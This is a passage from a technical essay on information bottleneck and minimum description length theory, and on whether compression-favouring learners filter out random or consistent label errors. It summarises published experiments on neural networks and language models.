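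Compression helps if the encoder is fixed before anyone looks at the training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed then depends on the entropy of the representation. With 2 bits of entropy and a target error of 1%, that number can be as high as 2¹⁰⁰. When the encoder learns from the data, low entropy doesn't provide even this guarantee.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument by adding a term for the encoder. Their theorem concerns the generalization gap, which is how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap is, with high probability, at most about

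√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n],

where φ is the encoder, S is the training set and n is the number of examples. The first term equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), the information Z holds about the input beyond what it holds about the label. The second is the amount of information the encoder holds about the particular training set.

The lookup table's first term is at most 1 bit because Z has only two values, but its second term is large. With 1,000 photographs, the table must contain at least about 469 bits to record which entries are slips. An encoder that reads the sight glass would be much the same whichever large sample it was trained on, so it holds little information about this particular sample. Kawaguchi and colleagues add that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

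The new term penalizes the lookup table but not the needle. If the clerk copies the needle, a representation that keeps only the needle has a first term of zero. One that keeps only the fuel level has a first term of 0.242 bits, because under the bound, differences between the fuel level and the needle count as superfluous. The theorem is about errors on new log entries from the same source, and the needle predicts those entries perfectly.

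### From encoder complexity to description length

The encoder term also connects the bottleneck to minimum description length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, split the information that representations hold about the training inputs into a part for a fixed encoder and a correction for having learned it. Let Xᵐ be all m training inputs together, θ the network's weights, and L(θ) the length of those weights in a code chosen beforehand. Then the correction, I(Xᵐ;φ), satisfies

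I(Xᵐ;φ) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ average L(θ).

The first step holds because the information an encoder shares with the data can't exceed the encoder's own entropy. The second holds because the weights determine the encoder, so its entropy can't exceed theirs. The third is Shannon's source coding theorem, which implies that no such code can have an average length below the entropy. The chain assumes that the weights have finite precision, as they do on any computer.

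The average description length is also an upper bound on Kawaguchi and colleagues' term, I(φ;S). If the weights take 200 bits on average to describe, the encoder can't store the 469 bits that identify the clerk's slips. A penalty on description length can therefore prevent the memorization that a penalty on I(X;Z) allows. But a small I(φ;S) doesn't imply a short description. An encoder with fixed random weights has learned nothing from the training set, so its I(φ;S) is zero, yet writing out its weights might take millions of bits.

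Yang and colleagues also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared several measures with the generalization gap. I(X;Z), averaged across layers, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap but a linear correlation of only 0.21. Adding encoder complexity, as Kawaguchi and colleagues propose, raised the linear correlation to 0.84. Yang and colleagues' own measure, derived from a prequential code, reached 0.92. These results concern how well networks predict new labels from the same collection, so they support description length as a guard against memorization but do not show whether it corrects consistent errors.

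### Compression in language models

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in large language models, mainly OLMo2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved throughout training. X is the text so far, and Y is the text that follows.

The bins used in 2017 would take too much memory at this scale, so Conklin and colleagues used a soft-entropy estimator. It scales each internal vector to length 1, discarding its original length, and compares its direction with 100 random directions. It then spreads each vector over those directions, with more weight on the closer ones. Averaging over many vectors gives a single distribution, whose entropy measures how varied the representations are. Repeating the calculation for vectors that share an input or output shows how much that input or output reduces the entropy.

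Most long passages occur only once, so the researchers couldn't estimate a distribution for each one. They used n-gram back-off, which here means grouping contexts by one to four neighboring tokens (words or parts of words) and ignoring the rest. They used the same number of tokens for the text before each point as for the text after it.

They also simplified the bound, because calculating the true bottleneck curve for natural language was infeasible. They used the line I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) instead and measured a model's closeness to it by the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z). They acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true curve. Back-off weakens the bound further, because the data-processing inequality guarantees it only if X includes everything Z depends on, and a model's representations depend on the whole preceding passage, not just its last few tokens. "Optimal" here therefore means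 close to a useful reference line rather than to a calculated optimum.

OLMo2 7B followed the two-phase pattern. Information about both input and output rose at first. As its predictions began to improve more slowly, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady, and the ratio moved toward 1. With wider contexts, both quantities fell in the second phase. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter one drifted away from the line late in training.

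Across 47 models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, including mathematics and graduate-level science. The correlation was higher, at 0.76, for the amount of information that representations hold about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. Raters often prefer correct answers, so this measure partly reflects accuracy. Both results suggest that better models keep more of what is useful, but a comparison of finished models can't show that compression caused the higher scores.

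None of these measurements includes W. A model that reached the optimum for next-token prediction would keep whatever the preceding text reveals about the following text and discard the rest. If writers repeat a misconception, it helps to predict what they write, just as a jammed needle helps to predict the log. Near-optimal compression for next-token prediction therefore need not favor the truth. The model may also keep the correct answer if enough other text depends on it.

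## Minimum description length: which rule is shortest, and when it is the true one

Unlike the bottleneck penalty, minimum description length (MDL) heavily penalizes a lookup table of the clerk's entries. Whether it also favors a rule based on the fuel level depends on how long the competing rules are, how well each predicts the log, and how many entries there are.

### Two ways to measure length

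A sender has the photographs and the log, and a recipient has only the photographs. The sender has to transmit the log in as few bits as possible. With a two-part code, the sender first transmits a rule and then whatever else the recipient needs to recover the exact entries. The rule assigns a probability to each possible entry, and an entry with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to send. If the rule gives "full" a probability of 0.9, the entry "full" takes 0.15 bits and "empty" takes 3.32.

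The rule needs a code too. The recipient must be able to tell where the rule ends, so no rule's code may be the beginning of another's. This implies the Kraft inequality: the sum of 2^−L(rule) over all rules is at most 1. Short codes are therefore scarce. If eight rules have three-bit codes, no other rule can have a code. If 2^−L(rule) is read as the rule's prior probability, choosing the shortest total description amounts to choosing the rule with the highest posterior probability. But according to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, MDL is not just Bayesian statistics, because it also allows codes that do not come from a prior.

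Memorizing random errors does not shorten a two-part code, because listing them takes about as many bits in the rule as in the corrections that follow it.

Two-part codes are awkward for neural networks because writing out millions of weights at full precision can take far more bits than the labels. Rounding the weights helps somewhat. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber observed in 1997 that some trained networks sit in a "flat" region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the fit, so the weights need fewer digits.

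A prequential code avoids sending the weights altogether. Sender and recipient agree on a learning procedure, including the architecture and the random starting weights. The sender encodes the first entry using the untrained network's prediction. Both parties then train on that entry and use the result to encode the second, and so on. The total is

L_preq = Σᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ)),

where pᵢ comes from training on the first i − 1 entries. At the end, the recipient can train the final network without receiving a single weight.

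The simplest case uses only a running estimate of how often the entry is "full", without photographs. One standard estimate, after m entries of which m₁ were "full", is (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1). If the first four entries are all "full", the predicted probabilities of "full" are 0.5, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.875, and the four entries take 1.87 bits to encode instead of 4.

A prequential total includes the bits for both the rule and the data. To estimate the length of the learned rule, one can subtract the bits the final network would have needed to encode all the entries. The remainder is the extra bits used because the early predictions were poor. Suppose a network needs 1 bit per entry for the first 200 entries, while it is still guessing, and 0.47 bits per entry after that. The rule's estimated length is 200 × 0.53, or about 106 bits. By this measure, a rule is short if the network learns it from few examples.

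### When a longer rule becomes worth its cost

Some of the uncertainty in the labels remains whichever rule one uses. Removing it from the comparison leaves a simple expected total, which Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write as

L(rule) + N × d(rule).

N is the number of labels. The excess, d, is how many more bits per label the rule needs, on average, than the best possible prediction from the input. It is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the bottleneck equations.

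Take a short rule A and a longer rule B that predicts better. B has the smaller total when L(B) + N·d(B) is less than L(A) + N·d(A), which rearranges to

N > [L(B) − L(A)] / [d(A) − d(B)].

The numerator is the one-time cost of the longer rule, and the denominator is what it saves on each label.

Suppose a company trains one network on the logs of many depots. A shortcut rule predicts "full" whenever a delivery truck is in the yard. It takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.25 bits per label. A robust rule uses the sight glass reading. It takes 1,100 bits and has an excess of 0.05 bits per label. A third rule identifies each depot from its background and reproduces its clerk's habits, including whether the clerk copies a faulty gauge. It takes 6,100 bits but has no excess. The expected totals, in bits, are as follows.

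| Labels | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-reading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 1,150 | 6,100 |
| 5,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 6,100 |
| 24,000 | 6,100 | 2,300 | 6,100 |
| 100,000 | 25,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 51,100 | 6,100 |

MDL selects the shortcut below 1,000/0.20 = 5,000 labels, the robust rule, which reads the fuel, from there to 5,000/0.05 = 100,000 labels, and the environment-reading rule above that. If the robust rule took more than 4,900 bits to describe, MDL would never select it and would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment-reading rule at 24,000 labels.

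The same formula covers the three kinds of labels at the original depot. If the clerk reads the sight glass and makes random errors 10% of the time, a rule based on the sight glass that allows for this error rate has no excess. A shorter rule may beat it on a small log, but a longer rule cannot beat it on average.

If the clerk copies a needle that sticks at "full" on 10% of days, the sight-glass rule needs about 0.235 more bits per entry than the rule that reads the needle. If the sight-glass rule is 1,000 bits shorter, the needle rule still gives the shorter total description after about 4,300 entries. If the needle sticks on only one day in a thousand, the difference is 0.0057 bits per entry, and a 200-bit advantage keeps the sight-glass rule ahead for about 35,000 entries. A length penalty can therefore keep the true rule ahead for a while despite consistent errors in the data, and for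 longer if the errors are rare or hard to describe.

If the needle never sticks in training, neither rule has any excess, so MDL selects the shorter one at every sample size N, whereas the bottleneck leaves them tied. A large needle on a white dial could easily be simpler to read than fuel behind dirty glass, which would make the needle rule the shorter one.

### A test with colored digits

Marty and colleagues tested whether ordinary neural networks switch between rules where this formula predicts. They used handwritten digits from EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 images, and asked networks to say whether each digit was 5 or higher. Each image could contain three cues:

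- The shape of the digit determines the label, except that the researchers flip a chosen share of labels at random.
- The digit is red or green. In one environment, red goes with high labels and green with low ones, while in the other environment the colors are reversed.
- A watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost column, comes from a bank of K patterns specific to the environment. It shows which way round the colors are, but a network has to memorize 2K patterns to use it.

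To estimate the length of each rule, the researchers made data sets in which they shuffled every feature except the one under study, so that a network could learn only from that feature. They then computed the prequential code length and subtracted the code length of the labels under the final network, as described above. Retraining after every label would have been too slow, so they retrained at exponentially growing sample sizes. They measured each rule's average code length per label on held-out images from the original mixture. They also included partly trained versions of each rule, which are shorter but less accurate.

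Separately, they trained small networks with two hidden layers on samples of different sizes. To see which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. They counted a switch when the drop for one cue became larger than the drop for another.

Scenario A compares a shortcut, color, with the robust rule, digit shape. It has no watermarks or flipped labels, and 75% of images come from one environment. Color alone therefore predicts 75% of labels, leaving 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while shape predicts every label. Both the calculation and the trained networks favored color when there were few images but switched to shape when there were more.

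Scenario B compares the robust rule with the environment-reading rule. The two environments are equally common, so color alone does not help predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of labels, which limits digit shape to 85% accuracy, and used 50 watermarks for each environment. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate sample sizes, then switched to the watermark and color with more data.

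At that point, the networks had learned something worse than a rule that fails in new environments. The researchers choose the color after flipping the label, so the color matches the recorded label even where that label is wrong about the digit. The flips are random with respect to the digit's shape, but anyone who can read both watermark and color can predict them exactly. They are therefore consistent errors in the sense used here, and the rule that gives the shortest description with enough data reproduces all of them. The digit rule has an excess of 0.61 bits per label, so it gives the shorter description only while the total excess is less than the number of bits needed to memorize 100 watermarks.

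The researchers then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks. Across all configurations, the sample sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with those the formula predicted. Networks stopped relying on color sooner when the colors were noisier, and on shape sooner when the digits were noisier.

This is strong evidence for the formula in a simple setting, and it is more interesting because the networks had no explicit MDL penalty. But the measure of length comes from training the same kind of network on each cue alone, so the experiment shows that how fast a network learns each cue separately predicts which one it will use when they appear together. It does not show that there is a measure of simplicity independent of the learner.

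The candidate rules also use strictly separate cues, so the theory predicts abrupt switches, whereas the networks moved gradually and used a mixture of cues near the crossover. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually contain many partly predictive features that interact, and may have no single dominant cue. They suggest that limiting the amount of training data could sometimes keep a network in the robust window. This is hard without knowing where the window is, and methods that look for a rule that works equally well in every environment address the same problem more directly.

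### When the shortest description finds the true process

With enough data, MDL selects the environment-reading rule because that rule describes exactly how the labels arose. This is one case of a general result, which is the best theoretical argument that MDL favors truth.

Suppose one rule in the class, T, gives the true probabilities of the entries. A rival rule, H, has a shorter total only if it assigns the recorded entries a probability more than 2^(L(H) − L(T)) times as high as T does. Because the entries follow T, the average of that ratio is at most 1. The ratio therefore exceeds 2^k with probability at most 2^−k, a property that Grünwald and Roos call no-hypercompression. A rival 20 bits longer than T has less than one chance in a million of having a shorter total.

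T may have infinitely many rivals, but by the Kraft inequality the sum of 2^−L(H) over all rules is at most 1. We can therefore choose a finite set of rules so that all the others together contribute as little to the sum as we like. The chance that any of those others beats T is then also as small as we like. Each rule in the finite set other than T has some fixed excess per label, so T overtakes it once N is large enough. MDL therefore selects T with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows, a property statisticians call consistency.

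In 1991, Barron and Cover proved a broader theorem that also establishes how fast a two-part code converges. As Grünwald and Roos summarize it, the code must give enough weight to distributions close to the true one, and its lengths must satisfy a condition slightly stricter than the Kraft inequality. Grünwald points out that choosing the best-fitting rule without penalizing complexity typically lacks this guarantee when the class of rules is rich enough, such as polynomials of every degree. This method can keep fitting noise no matter how much data there is.

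Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, first published in 1964, extends the idea to every process a computer can simulate. Instead of selecting one rule, it averages the predictions of all programs in a general-purpose language, giving a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. If some program of K bits describes the true process, the average assigns any sequence of entries at least 2^−K times the probability that the true process does. Its total code length therefore exceeds the true process's by at most K bits, however long the sequence, so the excess per entry shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows. The procedure is impractical because no program can find the shortest program for every data set.

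But in all these results, "true" refers to the process that produced the labels, including its errors. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) states that good compression implies fast learning, and defines learning as finding a hypothesis close to an imagined "true state of the world". Mathematically, that state is a probability distribution over the data. At the depot, it is the distribution of the clerk's entries given the photograph, p(y|x).

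This is the same target as the ideal bottleneck's, so random slips again do no lasting harm. But if the clerk copies readings from a faulty needle, consistency guarantees that MDL will eventually learn the fault. Including the correct rule for fuel in the class doesn't help, because that rule is false under the theorem's definition.

### Languages with a known grammar

When the true process generates the labels without error, both meanings of "true" coincide. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to predict the next symbol in six artificial languages. Each language has a known grammar that assigns a probability to every string, and the researchers had a "golden" network for each language that reproduced those probabilities.

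They compared MDL with two common penalties on the size of a network's weights: L1, the sum of their absolute values, and L2, the sum of their squares. Neither measures information, so a tiny weight with enough decimal places could encode an entire training text while adding almost nothing to either penalty. MDL counts the bits needed to describe the network's units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction. Under this code, 1,117/50,000 takes more bits than 1/10, even though it is the smaller number.

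MDL's length term changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it. The researchers instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The starting population included the golden network, so the experiment tests whether the search keeps a correct rule under each objective, not whether training would find one.

The table shows how far the selected networks' loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum when the search could change both architecture and weights.

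| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in order | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets, one type | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets, two types | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested additions | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

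(The negative figure is possible because the test set is finite. The networks without a penalty still had a size limit of three times the golden network.)

The other objectives look even worse than their scores, because in 16 of their 18 results the network assigned zero probability to a symbol that could come next. These zeros would have made the scores infinite, so the researchers replaced them with a tiny probability before scoring. MDL had this problem only in the English fragment.

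With the architecture fixed and only the weights free to change, MDL stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on every language, while L2 ended 39.3% above it on the English fragment. The researchers also ran gradient descent with L1, L2 and no penalty, starting from the correct weights, on the three languages where that was possible. Performance on the test strings got slightly worse in every case, and it fell more with L1 or L2 than with no penalty. They report no MDL result for this comparison.

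On the language with two types of brackets, the MDL search replaced the golden network, a correct rule that took 579 bits to describe, with a 327-bit network that needed about 9 more bits to encode the training strings. The total description was shorter, but the new network was 2% above the optimum on the test. In the fixed-architecture experiment, the search found a correct version of 490 bits. By the crossover formula, the training set would have to be about 19 times larger for that version to give a shorter total description than the 327-bit approximation. So even with perfect labels, the shortest description at a given sample size need not be the true rule.

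The results support MDL as a protection against overfitting in small networks. But the strings contained no errors, so the experiment didn't test what MDL would do with a text whose author consistently broke a rule of grammar.

### When no rule in the class is true

The consistency proof assumes that the class contains the process that generates the labels, or at least close approximations to it. Real classes often do not contain that process. MDL can then keep choosing a rule worse than the best one available, however much data it receives, as Grünwald and Langford proved in 2004 in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*.

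The construction has one good feature and an infinite list of poor ones, and each rule copies one feature. Suppose the good feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time and each poor one 30% of the time. Every poor feature matches the label on the easy 40% of examples, and each is an independent coin flip on the hard 60%.

Suppose that about 600 of 1,000 examples are hard. A given poor feature matches the label on all the hard examples with probability 2^−600. But the list of features is endless, so one of roughly the first 2^600 probably does. Specifying its position in the list takes about 600 bits, and it then needs no corrections. The good rule takes almost no bits to specify, but correcting its 200 errors takes about 722 bits. MDL therefore selects the poor feature, which is wrong on 30% of new examples.

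More data does not help, because the winning rule gets longer as the data grow. With 10,000 examples, a new lucky feature takes about 6,000 bits to encode, while the good rule's errors take about 7,220. In the earlier crossover calculation, each rule had a fixed length, so the more accurate rule won once N was large enough. Here, when the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, MDL can keep selecting rules that are wrong up to about 36% of the time. Grünwald and Langford show that Bayesian classification, which averages over rules, can fail by as much.

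This happens because the method, when it turns rules into probabilities, assumes that a rule's errors are equally likely on every input. That assumption is false in this construction. In one variant, the good rule is the best possible predictor but makes all its errors on hard examples. A depot clerk who misreads the sight glass only in fog would break the same assumption. The result is relevant to label errors because they often depend on the input in ways that nobody has modeled.

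The construction is artificial, but Grünwald and Roos report that Grünwald and van Ommen found the same problem in ordinary linear regression in 2017. MDL could choose very bad models there, even from a finite list and at quite large sample sizes, although it eventually found the best one. De Heide observed the problem in 2016 in regression on some real data sets.

Several repairs exist. One is to choose the rule that minimizes

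training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln N) / 2N],

where P is the rule's prior probability, 2^−L. For 1,000 examples this gives about 0.26 for the good rule and 0.46 for the lucky feature, so the good rule wins. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method approaches the lowest error rate in the class for any such prior. Its drawback, as Grünwald notes of similar modifications, is that the quantity it minimizes no longer has a natural interpretation as a code length.

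Another repair raises the probability each rule gives the data to a power η below 1, which multiplies the data part of the code length by η. With η = 0.5, correcting the good rule's errors counts as 361 bits, well below the 600 bits needed to specify the lucky feature. Grünwald and van Ommen developed a way to learn a suitable η from the data in the Bayesian case, and Grünwald and Roos expect the approach to work for MDL methods in general.

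Changing the set of rules can also avoid the failure. Grünwald and Langford note that the failure can't persist indefinitely if the set is simple enough in a technical sense, and that some decision-tree methods avoid it by allowing a different error rate in each branch. They concede that their proof covers rules with yes-or-no outputs, whereas neural networks usually output probabilities that vary with the input. They left open whether a similar failure affects such networks.

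These repairs restore convergence to the best available predictor of the labels, which was already the target. If the clerk copies a faulty needle, a repaired method will more reliably learn to predict the needle's reading, errors included.

### The choice of description language

The lengths in these comparisons depend on the language the rules are written in. The needle rule is short in a language with a built-in command for finding a needle on a dial, but the sight-glass rule may be shorter in one with a built-in command for finding the surface of a liquid. Grünwald acknowledges that a hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so a method that lets people pick any code that seems reasonable is "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

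The standard reply is the invariance theorem from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs that produce the same data differ in length by at most a constant that does not grow with the data, because one can write an interpreter for either language in the other.

The crossover formula shows when this reply holds. Suppose changing the language adds 2,000 bits to the robust rule's disadvantage against the shortcut. If the robust rule saves 0.20 bits per label, the crossover still happens, but at 15,000 labels instead of 5,000. If both rules predict the training labels perfectly, the robust rule has no saving to offset its disadvantage, and the language decides which rule wins at every sample size. The choice of language therefore matters most when the labels always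 match the truth in training, which is also when choosing between the rules depends most on a preference for short ones.

Grünwald answers that MDL does not permit just any code. Refined MDL, a later version of the method, uses a single code for a whole family of rules, the one that minimizes the worst-case extra length over all possible data. The penalty depends on how many distinguishable patterns the family can fit, and it stays the same when the family's formulas are rewritten in other terms.

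Grünwald illustrates this with two laws from psychology that relate a light's physical intensity, x, to its perceived brightness. Stevens's law has the form axᵇ and Fechner's has the form a·ln(x + b), so both have two adjustable numbers. In one study, researchers generated many samples of four measurements from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. The wrong law, Stevens's, fitted better 67% of the time because it can fit a wider range of patterns. Refined MDL penalizes it for that flexibility and prefers Fechner's law when the two fit equally well.

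This answer works well for a short list of well-behaved statistical models. Grünwald grants that some subjectivity returns when the list is infinite or when the ideal code does not exist, which is the case for most models of practical interest. He considers this much milder than a free choice of codes, since one can calculate how much each choice affects the result. A neural network that could learn either the needle or the sight glass is far from meeting these conditions, and so is a component that answers questions about the information inside a model, so length penalties on it face the same difficulty.

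In practice, a neural network's description language is its learning procedure, which includes the architecture, the optimizer and the starting weights. Marty and colleagues point out that a learner can have built-in knowledge of a task, which changes the length of every rule. They suggest that pretraining on varied data shortens the description of robust rules, so a network can learn them from fewer labels. In the example with many depots, cutting the robust rule from 1,100 bits to 300 would let it overtake the shortcut at 1,000 labels instead of 5,000. But pretraining could also make individual depots easier to recognize. If it also cut the environment-reading rule from 6,100 bits to 1,300, the robust rule would lose its lead at 20,000 labels instead of 100,000.

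## Random errors and consistent errors in training data

A learner that favors short descriptions should filter out random errors, which it would have to list one by one, and learn consistent errors, which it can describe with a single rule. Researchers can test this prediction on trained networks.

### Training on contradictory solutions

Krestnikov tested this prediction by training small language models from scratch on math problems such as "expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x". The main corpus contains 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In the random-error version, the incorrect solution contains an arbitrary mistake, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the coherent version, every incorrect solution to a given type of problem makes the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

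The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a particular wrong one. This measure is misleading when an error can take several forms. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem in the corpus are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Its pairwise accuracy on this problem is 100%, although the probability it gives the correct answer is no higher than that answer's frequency in the corpus.

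Krestnikov therefore uses the aggregate share, which compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

p(correct) / [p(correct) + sum of p(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions].

A model that reproduces the corpus frequencies scores exactly 50%, whether the errors take one form or many.

The correct solution had an aggregate share of 59.0% against random errors at 86 million parameters, the largest of the four main sizes. The same models had a pairwise accuracy of 87.4%, which overstates the excess over chance about fourfold. The table includes results from a second corpus, in which each problem has either a correct or an incorrect solution.

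| Parameters | Main corpus, random errors | Second corpus, random errors | Second corpus, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Models trained on the main corpus show no preference for the correct solution below 86 million parameters. A model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many strings, most of them wrong, so the low scores don't mean that small models favor wrong answers. In a related test, models with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% even after training on an error-free corpus.

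The share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8% against a coherent false rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which tends to make them more probable. For problems whose two solutions were the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, so the models barely favored either system.

These results replace stronger claims in the first version of the paper, from March 2026. The November version withdraws the claims that the effect appears at every size, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system.

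A learner that compressed the data ideally would score 50% on this measure, whether the errors were random or followed a coherent rule. Half of the solutions are correct, and with enough data MDL converges to the true distribution of the text, errors included. If the errors were random, the learner would spread the other 50% of the probability over many wrong answers, so the correct answer would be the most likely single one. If they followed a coherent rule, it would put all of that probability on one wrong answer, making it as likely as the correct one.

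The models' generated answers fit this account. Models with 86 million parameters, always choosing the most likely next token, solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors but only 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Pairwise accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model favors truth itself, but it is relevant to which answer the model will give.

Random and consistent errors also have different effects when correct solutions are in the minority. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency. Models trained on errors from a coherent false rule followed the majority. The smallest models favored the false rule in 72% of pairs when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

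### Testing the compression explanation

Krestnikov ran two experiments to find out whether description length causes the preference. Both failed to show that it does.

One experiment randomly assigned each problem one of several incompatible false rules. With ten rules, describing the corpus takes about 3.3 extra bits per problem to specify which rule applies, so the correct system should gain an advantage. Pairwise accuracy rose from 79.1% with two rules to 90.1% with ten, but the aggregate share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The apparent gain came from splitting the wrong answers into more forms.

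The other experiment tested false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. Rules with more constants take more bits to describe, so under the compression account the correct answer's share should rise with the number of constants. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The one-constant rule is an exception to the finding that models do not filter out consistent errors, because the correct answer's share stayed above 50% against it at every model size. This result also contradicts the compression account, since the false rule that takes the fewest bits should have been the strongest competitor. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule explain the result.

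A third experiment varied how predictable the errors were. In three versions of the corpus, each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the true product plus one of ten fixed offsets. One, two or three digits in the problem determined which offset was used. The table shows the correct answer's share for models with 474 million parameters, measured against the same set of possible wrong answers in each case.

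| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

(The random draw and the calculation on all the numbers chose from the full set of possible wrong answers, not just the ten offsets.)

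Making the selector learnable moved the share from about 5 points above the null to about 7 points below it. The contrast between random and learnable errors held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The calculation on all the numbers is as deterministic as the one-digit rule, but it had the same effect as random errors, so whether an error counts as consistent depends on what the model can learn.

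The models still gave the correct answer nearly twice as much probability as the wrong answer selected by the one-digit rule, so they had not simply adopted the false rule. The averages imply roughly 43% for the correct answer, 23% for the wrong answer the rule selected and a third for other wrong answers. Part of the fall could therefore reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems, so the models trained on them may not have been equally competent.

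These experiments show that the predictability of errors matters, but they do not establish that compression is the mechanism, because a learnable selector is easier to predict and also takes less space to store. They also do not settle how large commercial models behave, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production systems. The evidence comes mainly from synthetic mathematics, the billion-parameter results rest on two runs per condition, and one older architecture with 413 million parameters barely showed the effect.

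One result hints that links between problems could help. When Krestnikov added tasks that checked answers against one another, pairwise accuracy against a coherent rule rose from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million parameters. He did not measure the aggregate share in that case.

### Bottleneck penalties with noisy labels

Krestnikov's models had no explicit compression penalty. In *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (AAAI 2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues studied what happens when a model is trained with such a penalty and some of the labels are wrong. They argue that the standard bottleneck is inherently vulnerable to wrong labels, because a representation that keeps everything about the recorded label also keeps its errors.

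The variational bottleneck did worse than an ordinary network in tests on CIFAR-10 with artificially corrupted labels. With 40% of labels changed in a way that depended on the class, its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 77.8% for the ordinary network. With 50% symmetric noise, which treats all classes alike, the ordinary network reached 79.4% while the bottleneck network stayed at 10%, the level of chance.

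That collapse likely came from the variational loss or the way training optimized it. The network learned nothing, so it did not memorize the labels. Huang and colleagues multiply the compression term by β, and their setting of 0.01 corresponds to 100 in the notation used here. The formula from Wu, Fischer and colleagues gives a threshold of about 5 for ten equally common classes with half the labels moved to other classes, so the ideal bottleneck's threshold doesn't explain the collapse either.

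An information bottleneck for networks of linked documents showed a pattern closer to memorization. With 40% label noise, its accuracy rose from 22.9% to 69.5% in the first 20 passes through the data, then fell to 55.1% by the 100th.

Huang and colleagues propose that a representation should be "minimal-sufficient-clean". It should keep what predicts the clean label, discard the rest of the input, and exclude information about label errors. Since nobody knows which labels are clean, their method, LaT-IB, uses two encoders. One produces S, which is meant to capture the clean labels, and the other produces T, which is meant to capture the errors. The method minimizes

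−I(S,T;Y) + βI(X;S,T) + γI(S;T|Y).

The first term rewards predicting the recorded labels, the second penalizes information about the input, and the third penalizes overlap between S and T beyond what the label explains. These terms alone don't determine which encoder gets the clean labels, so training starts with a warm-up for the S encoder. The method then treats examples as probably clean if S predicts their labels well and the two encoders produce similar outputs, and as probably wrong if S predicts their labels poorly and the outputs differ. It trains S on the first group and T on the second before optimizing the full objective.

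The table shows accuracy on image datasets with real labeling mistakes. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N use labels from human annotators, and the "worst" set is a version with especially many errors. ProMix is an existing method for cleaning noisy labels.

| Labels | Variational bottleneck | ProMix, then bottleneck | LaT-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregated | 86.1% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 73.8% | 91.2% | 88.0% |
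| CIFAR-100N | 53.3% | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| Animal-10N | 76.3% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

LaT-IB clearly beats the plain bottleneck. Huang and colleagues also prove that cleaning the labels first works less well than a single combined method, but the proof assumes that both remove noise equally well. In practice, ProMix did better on two of the four datasets.

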